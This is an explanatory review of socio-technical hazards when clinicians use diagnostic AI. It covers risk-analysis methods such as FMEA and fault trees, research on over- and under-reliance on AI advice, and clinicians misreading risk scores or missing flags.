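# Socio-technical hazards in clinician-AI diagnosis and the limits of traditional risk analysis

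## Diagnostic AI and the traditional methods of risk analysis

Diagnostic AI is software that gives a clinician a finding, a diagnosis or a risk estimate for a patient. Much of it classifies images, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a possible bleed on a brain scan. More recent systems use large language models, which take a written description of the patient and return likely diagnoses with reasons. A clinician nearly always decides how to use the software's output, so the diagnosis depends on how well the clinician and the software work together.

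Most published studies of clinician-AI pairs are favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025. Of the 88 on diagnostic interpretation, 75 reported a benefit, 11 a neutral result and 2 a negative one. Most measured short-term performance on a set task, and few tracked what happened to patients afterwards. Safety bodies are more worried. According to ReachMD's *ECRI* (2026), the US patient-safety organisation ECRI put diagnostic AI first on its list of concerns for 2026 and treated it as a problem of whole organisations more than of software.

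Hospitals and device makers had methods for identifying risks in advance long before clinicians began using AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each step of a process could fail. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it.

### Who reads first, and who decides

Clinicians and diagnostic AI share the work in three common ways: the AI reads the case first, gives a second opinion, or sorts cases before anyone reads them.

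When the AI reads first, the clinician sees its answer before forming a view. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians, who had an hour for up to six written cases. One group first saw the diagnoses and next steps proposed by a specially instructed version of GPT-4, then wrote down their own. With images and recordings, an AI that reads first often narrows the clinician's search. Strong and colleagues describe a system for newborns' brain-wave recordings that turns about an hour of signal into roughly five seconds of sound. Listeners detected seizures from the sound about as accurately as experienced neurophysiologists who reviewed the full recording.

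The other group in the trial by Everett and colleagues used the AI as a second opinion. These physicians answered first, then saw the model's analysis beside their own and could revise. They averaged 82%, compared with 85% for the group that saw the AI's answer first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two AI groups could have been due to chance, and the model by itself averaged 87%. Another design presents the AI's output together with the case. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares this "co-pilot" design with one in which physicians commit to a diagnosis first; accuracy rose substantially in both.

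In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) put a language model into daily use as a second opinion at 16 clinics in Kenya. While a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma) typed up the visit, the model checked the record in the background and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice. Among 9,347 patients, the model made no significant difference to treatment failure within 14 days, but expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had access to the model.

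*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on German breast-screening software with a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the mammogram unaided. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times, radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Images that the software scored highly went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

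AI software sorts scans before any human looks at them. The German software also tagged 59.4% of the scans in the AI group, those it rated least suspicious, as "normal". In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read each examination that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read each one it scored as high risk. This cut the number of readings from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

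In all three arrangements the clinician makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Strong and colleagues note. Britain's EDITH trial, which began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, keeps human oversight too. In Britain, two readers normally judge each mammogram independently and a third settles disagreements, as ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* explains. The trial registry ISRCTN lists three arms and 660,000 women at about 30 centres. One arm keeps the two human readers, and the AI's role in the trial is to assist a human expert, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*. Zhang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that at least one radiologist will still read every scan.

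However, sorting lets the software influence how much human attention a case gets. Eisemann and colleagues found that the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for unclassified ones. Some of that gap must come from the tagged images being easier to read. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged scans to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers.

### Harm, hazard, failure and risk

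Harm is injury or damage to health, such as a cancer that grows untreated or surgery that the patient did not need. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A mammogram that shows a tumour but sits in the "normal" pile is a hazard, and it leads to harm only if nobody catches the error in time. A failure occurs when a component or a step does not do what it should, as when a server crashes or a technician skips a check. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, as in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

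People easily confuse a hazard with its causes. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for a form of radiotherapy in which staff make a new treatment plan from an image taken during the session. The accident to avoid is "patient injured from radiation", and the corresponding hazard is "radiation delivered incorrectly". The paper lists twelve recurring causes, including distraction, rushing, poor training, typing errors and software downtime. If a hospital fixes the software, the hazard can still arise from the other causes.

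The system in these definitions is socio-technical, which means it includes people, technology, tasks and organisation as one working whole. In a screening programme, it includes the radiologists, the AI, the worklist on the radiologists' screens, the number of scans they must read in a morning, and the rule for which scans get a second reading.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the parts. The procedure that Foote and colleagues outline for radiotherapy is much the same elsewhere:

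1. A team from several professions maps the process, one step after another.
2. For each step, the team lists the failure modes, meaning the ways in which that step could fail to do what it should.
3. For each failure mode, it writes down the causes and the effects on the patient.
4. It scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for occurrence (how likely the failure is), severity (how bad the effect would be if nobody caught it) and detectability (how hard the failure is to catch in time).
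5. It multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, and ranks the failure modes by it.
6. It adds safeguards, usually from the top of the list down, and scores again.

The formula is:

Risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. A higher detectability score means the failure is harder to detect, and a 10 means that staff would almost certainly miss it.

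These scores are judgements, and their product can mislead. A rare, fairly easy-to-detect failure that kills the patient (occurrence 2, severity 10, detectability 3) gets 60, while a frequent nuisance (occurrence 7, severity 3, detectability 5) gets 105. Many teams therefore also review every failure mode with a high severity score, whatever its rank.

Teams that use FMEA seriously revisit their analyses. Foote and colleagues cite one group that lowered the risk priority numbers of its top 20 failure modes by designing workflows and checklists for adaptive radiotherapy. Another group reviewed its FMEA after a year of treatments and found that some of its original concerns did not apply and that several unanticipated failures had occurred.

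### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, and works down through whatever could cause it, stopping at basic events that need no further breakdown. The levels are connected by gates, which show whether all the events below must happen for the event above to happen (an AND gate) or any one of them is enough (an OR gate).

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, illustrates this with two pumps that supply a tank. Either pump can deliver enough water alone, so the top event, too little water, requires both to fail, and an AND gate sits beneath it. Each pump has four basic events under an OR gate, any of which could stop it. Any fault in pump A combined with any fault in pump B causes the top event, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Engineers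 call these minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. They are useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one member means that a single failure can make the whole system fail.

Where failure data exist, the analyst can also calculate a probability. For events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

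OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule subtracts the probability that none of the events happens from 1. When the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer. Both formulas assume the events are independent, meaning that one event doesn't change the probability of another. If each pump fails once in 100 runs, independently of the other, both fail together once in 10,000 runs.

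Teikari counts human errors as basic events, so a fault tree for a hospital can include a nurse who misses an alarm.

### Origins and arrival in medicine

Engineers developed both methods when, as Teikari points out, systems were commonly built from mechanical and electrical components. The US military set out a procedure for FMEA in 1949, NASA's contractors used it in the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile, and the aerospace and nuclear industries adopted it. Engineers later applied both methods to software.

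Medical device makers learned of both methods through ISO 14971, which was first published in 2000 and whose guidance describes them. Hospitals began using FMEA at about the same time. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, began requiring them to examine high-risk processes before anything had gone wrong, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a version of FMEA for health care the next year. Radiotherapy departments became especially heavy users, and in 2016 a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended FMEA and fault trees to them. Foote and colleagues recount that the group's report attributed errors in radiotherapy more often to workflow and process than to equipment and software.

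### A scan lost in transfer

Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort brain scans from its emergency department. The scanner sends each scan to the AI server, and if the software finds signs of bleeding, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. One night a scan never reaches the server. It appears on the list without a flag, just like a scan that the AI has checked and found clear, so a patient with a bleed waits in the routine queue. The failure is the lost transfer, the hazard is an urgent scan that waits without a flag, and the harm is brain damage from late treatment. Many of the potential errors that Foote and colleagues identified similarly involved the transfer of information between systems from different vendors.

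An FMEA team would find this failure at the step "send scan to AI server". It might name three causes: a network fault, a wrong routing rule and a full disk. Suppose it scores occurrence at 4, severity at 8 and detectability at 7 (all the figures in this example are invented). The risk priority number is then 4 × 8 × 7 = 224. The detectability score is high because nobody can see the loss, so the remedy is to make it visible. Every few minutes, a small program could compare the scans sent with the results received and alert a technician to any gap. If that lowers the detectability score to 2, the risk priority number falls to 64.

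A fault tree shows how much protection the alert buys:

```
AI never receives the scan, and nobody notices   [AND]
├── Transfer fails                               [OR]
│   ├── network fault                  0.001
│   ├── wrong routing rule             0.0005
│   └── full disk                      0.0005
└── Alert fails                                  [OR]
    ├── comparison program is down     0.01
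    └── technician misses the alert    0.04
```

The OR rule gives a probability of about 0.002 for a failed transfer and about 0.05 for a failed alert. The AND rule multiplies these to give about 0.0001, or one scan in 10,000, compared with one in 500 without the alert. The tree also shows that most of the alert's failure probability comes from the technician, so adding a second person to the alert would help more than a more reliable program.

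The calculation assumes that the network fault and the alert failure are independent. If the network fault also silences the alert, that one fault is enough to cause the top event, and the figure rises to about one in 1,000. An analyst who knows about the shared network can redraw the tree to show this. The example suits both methods because the scan either arrived or did not, the hospital can count how often scans go missing, and engineers can put a safeguard at the point where they do.

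### When nothing is broken

Even if the scan arrives and the AI runs normally, the AI can miss a small bleed. Software that detects 95% of bleeds misses one in 20. Seeing no flag, the radiologist may then read the scan slightly faster than usual and report it as clear. In this case, the transfer worked, the software performed to its specification, and a qualified person read the scan as the procedure requires.

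Studies of real clinicians contain milder cases of the same thing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI raised physicians' scores on average, but in 8% of the second-opinion cases their score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted it. One possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Clinicians also sometimes fail to follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the Kenyan clinics. The experts rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinical officers followed it fully in 195, and the experts judged the officers' response to the advice clinically unjustified in 716.

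An FMEA team could list "radiologist misses the bleed" as a failure, and an analyst could add it to a fault tree as a basic event. Critics of both methods object that this records the mistake but not how the absence of an AI alert contributed to it. This leaves open what a hospital should look for, and with what method, when nothing is broken and the patient still goes home with the wrong diagnosis.

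## Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. The absence of a flag also counts as advice, so a radiologist who skims a brain scan because the software didn't flag it, and misses a bleed as a result, is over-relying on the software. Clinical officers in the Kenyan clinics under-relied on AI advice, seldom fully following red alerts that experts mostly judged sound.

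Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice as the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. A hospital therefore can't infer from a trust questionnaire how its clinicians use the software.

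Over-reliance can result from automation bias, or from a lack of time or knowledge to check the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, says under-reliance can result from people's confidence in their ability to decide without help, or from a belief that the system's advice is inferior, often called algorithm aversion. Many papers use "automation bias" and "over-reliance" interchangeably, but a bias is a tendency across many cases, so it can't be identified from a single wrong diagnosis.

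### Over-reliance and ordinary mistakes

When a radiologist misses a bleed on an unflagged scan, the missing flag may be to blame, but the radiologist might also have missed the bleed without any software. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. They classify only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

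| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

If a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person sticks to it, that is an ordinary mistake, not over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several schemes, and the one it calls traditional counts this case as over-reliance, which makes over-reliance look more common than it is. However, the stricter scheme only compares answers before and after the AI's advice, so it can't detect whether an unsure clinician would have taken a second look if the AI had not agreed.

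*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also restricts reliance to disagreements, and defines it as a probability:

Reliance level = P(final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

A radiologist who sides with the software in 30 of 50 disagreements has a reliance level of 0.6. This measures how much she relies on the software, but not whether she sided with it in the right cases.

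### Advice that is usually right

Suppose the software is right on 95% of brain scans, and an emergency physician working alone at night is right on 80%. She can't decide whether a faint bright patch is a bleed. The software rates the scan as clear, she accepts that rating, and the patient turns out to have a bleed. Did she rely on the software too much?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to answer. Reliance can be outcome-graded, based on whether the advice turned out to be right, or strategy-graded, based on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. She over-relied by the outcome standard but acted appropriately by the strategy standard. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard. They object that nobody can apply the outcome standard until the result is known, and that under it, one of two identical decisions can count as appropriate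 and the other as inappropriate. In their example, two loan applicants have exactly the same details and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but only one defaults. By the outcome standard, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once.

The strategy standard is also difficult to apply, because the result depends on what information goes into the expectation. If the expectation uses only average accuracy, the physician should follow the software on every scan, even when she can clearly see a bleed. As Fok and Weld point out, such a policy can never make the pair better than the AI alone. It would also make her review of the scan pointless. They suggest that people should consider the features of each case, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. A physician who knows that the software does badly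 on scans taken after surgery should examine those scans more closely.

A clinician is justified in trusting the advice when she has good reason to expect it to be better than her own judgement on this kind of case and sees no sign that it is wrong. The physician in the faint-patch case meets that test. She would have over-relied by either standard if the bleed had been large or the patient's symptoms had pointed strongly to one.

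Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic AI errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern and show no other sign. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often.

The patient with the bleed suffers the same harm whether or not the physician had reason to doubt the software. Training physicians to question it may reduce over-reliance, but does nothing when even a careful physician would have had no grounds for doubt. Most experiments can't separate these situations, so they count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance.

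### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, one for each kind of error. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's own errors that the person corrects after right advice:

Relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's own right answers that the person keeps after wrong advice:

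Relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

Each bracket stands for the number of cases that fit the description. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on both.

In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans and gets 80 right before seeing any advice. The software is right on 15 of the 20 scans she got wrong and wrong on 10 of the 80 she got right. After seeing its advice, she corrects 9 of the 15 and keeps her answer on 7 of the 10. Her relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. If she changes nothing where she and the software agree, she finishes with 80 + 9 − 3 = 86 right answers, compared with 85 for the software alone.

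If the software were worse, and wrong on 30 rather than 10 of the scans she got right, she would gain 9 right answers and lose 9, provided both her scores stayed the same. The advice would then leave her total unchanged. The same habits can therefore help with one system and be useless or harmful with another.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Participants who saw plain advice had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, meaning they resisted most of the wrong advice but also kept most of their own errors. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%.

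A score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. This happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the share of decisions that counted as appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as participants saw more detailed advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so participants raised the score simply by following it more often.

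Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The trial by Everett and colleagues does not meet this standard because neither group with AI outscored the model alone, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) also note in *AI Consilium*. A hospital might still welcome the improvement over conventional resources.

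The measures of reliance require that the clinician record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI reads the case first, there is no such diagnosis, and asking for one changes the workflow the researcher wants to study.

### Wrong advice in image reading

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment usually used as the benchmark for automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

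| Experience | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, RSNA, describes the accuracy of the most experienced group as falling from 82% to 45.5%. The 82% is their accuracy with correct AI advice, and the published comparison includes no unaided reading. If these radiologists would have scored 65% alone, for example, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and correct advice raised it by about 17. The experiment shows that the suggestions swayed even very experienced readers, but not how much less accurate wrong advice made them than they would have been without AI.

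In a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues compared how readers performed with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first interpreted mammograms unaided and did so again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the 60 cases in the final set, the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter pauses in the readers' gaze on these images when they had the AI.

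False alarms had the opposite effect. On images of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. The effects probably differed because readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. The unaided round always came first, so some of the change could have other causes, but those would not easily explain a drop of 32 points.

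AI false alarms can also mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers.

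### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can suggest almost any diagnosis and give fluent reasons for it, so a wrong answer may be harder to spot than a misplaced mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which one group saw recommendations that contained errors and the other saw error-free ones. Both groups could choose whether to use the recommendations. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that the wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. The trial has the same limitation as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, because it also compares wrong advice with correct advice.

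*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a simulation from Spain, did include an unaided group. In it, 13 family physicians held 260 consultations with virtual patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all of them but showed physicians its possible diagnoses in only about half. Where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it.

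Judging by the second figure, the physicians would probably have made most of the errors in the 55.8% without the AI. The 17-point gap suggests over-reliance, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant also helped physicians, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The benefit may be smaller in a real clinic, because the physicians without AI had no reference works and the study has authors affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

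Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases each in a study from Chengdu, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. The physicians diagnosed each case first without the model, again after seeing its ten suggestions, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's list didn't include the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve and some did worse.

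In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the second-opinion group also answered before seeing the model's advice, and its scores occasionally fell afterward. The model was more accurate on average than the physicians, so the trial is closer to real use of a good system than one in which half the advice is wrong. A lower score doesn't prove over-reliance, since a physician can also make an answer worse while revising it for other reasons.

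*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience that an AI is wrong. Its two experiments, with a total of 223 physicians, concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and the advice was a simple label, not text from a language model. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

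The labels did not predict whether the drug would help. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

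The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. This made the label seem correct, although a physician who looked only at treated patients would have seen the same recovery rate in both groups. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and physicians failed to notice that as well.

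Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI in general, to follow the labels more closely. In the first experiment, neither attitude significantly affected how they used the drug, which supports treating trust and reliance as separate. However, the physicians had only the label and the outcomes to guide them. A real patient's history and test results might have given them reason to doubt the AI sooner.

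*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) may illustrate under-reliance. In this trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model too little or asked it badly. The average scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

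### Trials in which the AI helped overall

In other studies, clinicians did clearly better with AI even though it sometimes made mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without it, at least four weeks apart. They were right in 91.7% of readings with the AI and 83.2% without, and their median time was 18.3% shorter with it.

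The pathologists were wrong in only 8.3% of readings with the AI, and some of those errors must have been their own, so they adopted an AI error in fewer than 8.3% of these readings. This does not show that they usually caught the AI's errors. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its users always follow it, they adopt an error in only 5% of cases, but their relative self-reliance is zero.

Sánchez summarises the results of the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening, with 105,934 women in the full analysis. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that screening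 with AI was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening programme and was not designed to isolate over-reliance. Some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the AI had given the mammograms low scores. If so, others found more cancers with the AI's help than were missed in this way.

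### Why the results differ

The rate of AI errors accounts for much of the contrast. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and on 47% of the cases in Chen's study. Researchers include many errors in their test sets so that they can measure how clinicians react to them. In MASAI, the AI group had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers. If the software missed one of those 8, and radiologists' sensitivity on such cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as it did in Chen's study, the loss would be about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The gain in MASAI was 1.4 per 1,000, so there could be a clear overall benefit despite serious over-reliance.

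A low error rate could also make clinicians more likely to accept any given error. A radiologist who has seen the software get hundreds of scans right has less reason to doubt the next result than a laboratory volunteer who has just watched it fail several times in an hour. Dratsch raised this concern about mammography screening in particular because the work is so repetitive and standardised. A laboratory figure for relative self-reliance therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a screening programme.

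Expertise helps readers resist wrong advice, but not consistently. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study ignored the false alarms, while those in the mammography experiment rated fewer than half of the cases correctly when the advice was wrong. Experience probably protects readers best when they can check the AI's finding against what they see. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease, so nobody could make that check, and the physicians made the same error as members of the public had in an earlier study by the same team. Experts also have less to gain from good advice, as the blood specialists in Chengdu found.

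There is little evidence that clinicians are harder to mislead if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The direct comparison by Everett and colleagues found no clear difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. Answering first may protect wrong answers as well as right ones. The participants who judged hotel reviews answered first, and they kept about 70% of their errors after the AI had given them the right answer.

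Routine work differs from laboratory experiments in time pressure, the consequences of mistakes and the presence of colleagues. In the German screening programme, radiologists who had already called a mammogram unsuspicious accepted fewer than half of the software's alerts, so they were not following it blindly. The errors also differ, because researchers can plant wrong advice on cases that most clinicians would get right alone, whereas a real system may fail on cases that are hard for everyone. In the Spanish simulation, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the hidden assistant in more than a third of the consultations where it was wrong. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overestimate how many correct diagnoses a real system would lead clinicians to abandon.

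## Misunderstanding what the AI output means

A clinician misunderstands an AI output when she takes it to mean something it doesn't. Suppose software gives a mammogram a score of 80 out of 100, which means only that the image looks more suspicious than most. A radiologist who reads this as an 80% chance of cancer has misunderstood it, whatever she then does about the patient.

Misunderstanding an AI's output differs from over-relying on it. A radiologist can know what an AI score means and how often it is misleading, yet still defer to it against her own judgement because the clinic is running late. She can also misread the score and still reach the right diagnosis because the image makes it clear. A clearer label may correct a misunderstanding, but it does little to stop a clinician from deferring to a score she already understands.

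Researchers can detect a misunderstanding directly only by asking clinicians what they think an output means, and few do. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that research on health professionals and AI has mostly studied whether they accept the tools, not whether they understand them. Most evidence of misunderstanding is therefore indirect and comes from what clinicians did after seeing an output.

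### A risk score taken for a diagnosis

Many radiology tools attach a number to each image. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is a score enough?* that these numbers have no shared meaning. One mammography product scores images from 1 to 10 and another gives percentages, and each company builds its scale from its own data. A software update can change the same image's score from 3 to 2. Radiologists may also use different thresholds for a biopsy, with one acting on a score of 2 and another only on a 3.

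When a disease is rare, even a very high AI risk score usually belongs to someone without it. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied two AI models on 129,385 Norwegian screening mammograms. Mammograms in the top 5% of risk scores were many times likelier than average to show cancer, but slightly under 90% of them did not. Even a perfect model would have put more than 5,500 mammograms without cancer in this group, because the top 5% is about 6,500 mammograms and the whole set contained only 947 cancers, counting those that appeared between screening rounds.

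Published accuracy figures can add to the confusion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) examined a widely used type of warning, a sepsis score that the electronic record recalculates during a hospital stay. When each patient was counted once, by their highest score, 14.5% of positive results were correct, compared with 4% when every prediction was counted separately. A doctor who assumes that the alert on her screen has a 14.5% chance of being correct therefore overestimates its reliability more than threefold.

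Bernstein and colleagues suggest that hospitals run the software on their own past cases and show the resulting error rates beside each score. In their example, 98% of mammograms that score 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 show no cancer, and 0.24% of those that score below 0.2 show cancer. They hypothesize that radiologists who see these figures will agree with each other more often and raise fewer false alarms, but say this still needs a trial.

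### No flag taken for a clean scan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about this mistake in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about software that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain. The software only moves suspicious scans up the queue. The FDA had information from real-world use suggesting that clinicians might not know this, so it reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blocked artery. Some products may not cover every artery in the brain.

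A missing flag can therefore mean that the software found nothing suspicious enough to flag, that its makers did not design it to look there, or, as with the scan lost in transfer, that it never received the images. All three can look the same on the radiologist's list.

Even when the software has examined the scan, how much a missing flag tells a clinician depends on the disease. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation*, tested a commercial program on 1,419 emergency head scans in Bulgaria. It detected 96.7% of bleeds but only 59.2% of ischaemic strokes, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. A missing flag was therefore good evidence against a bleed but weak evidence against an ischaemic stroke. The manufacturer does not disclose the program's threshold for raising a flag. In the same data, a lower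 threshold would have caught 86.1% of the ischaemic strokes with hardly any more false alarms. The treating clinicians never saw the program's results, so the study did not test how they would interpret a missing flag.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, many of the nine radiologists assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little, although they could not see how it was set. They showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

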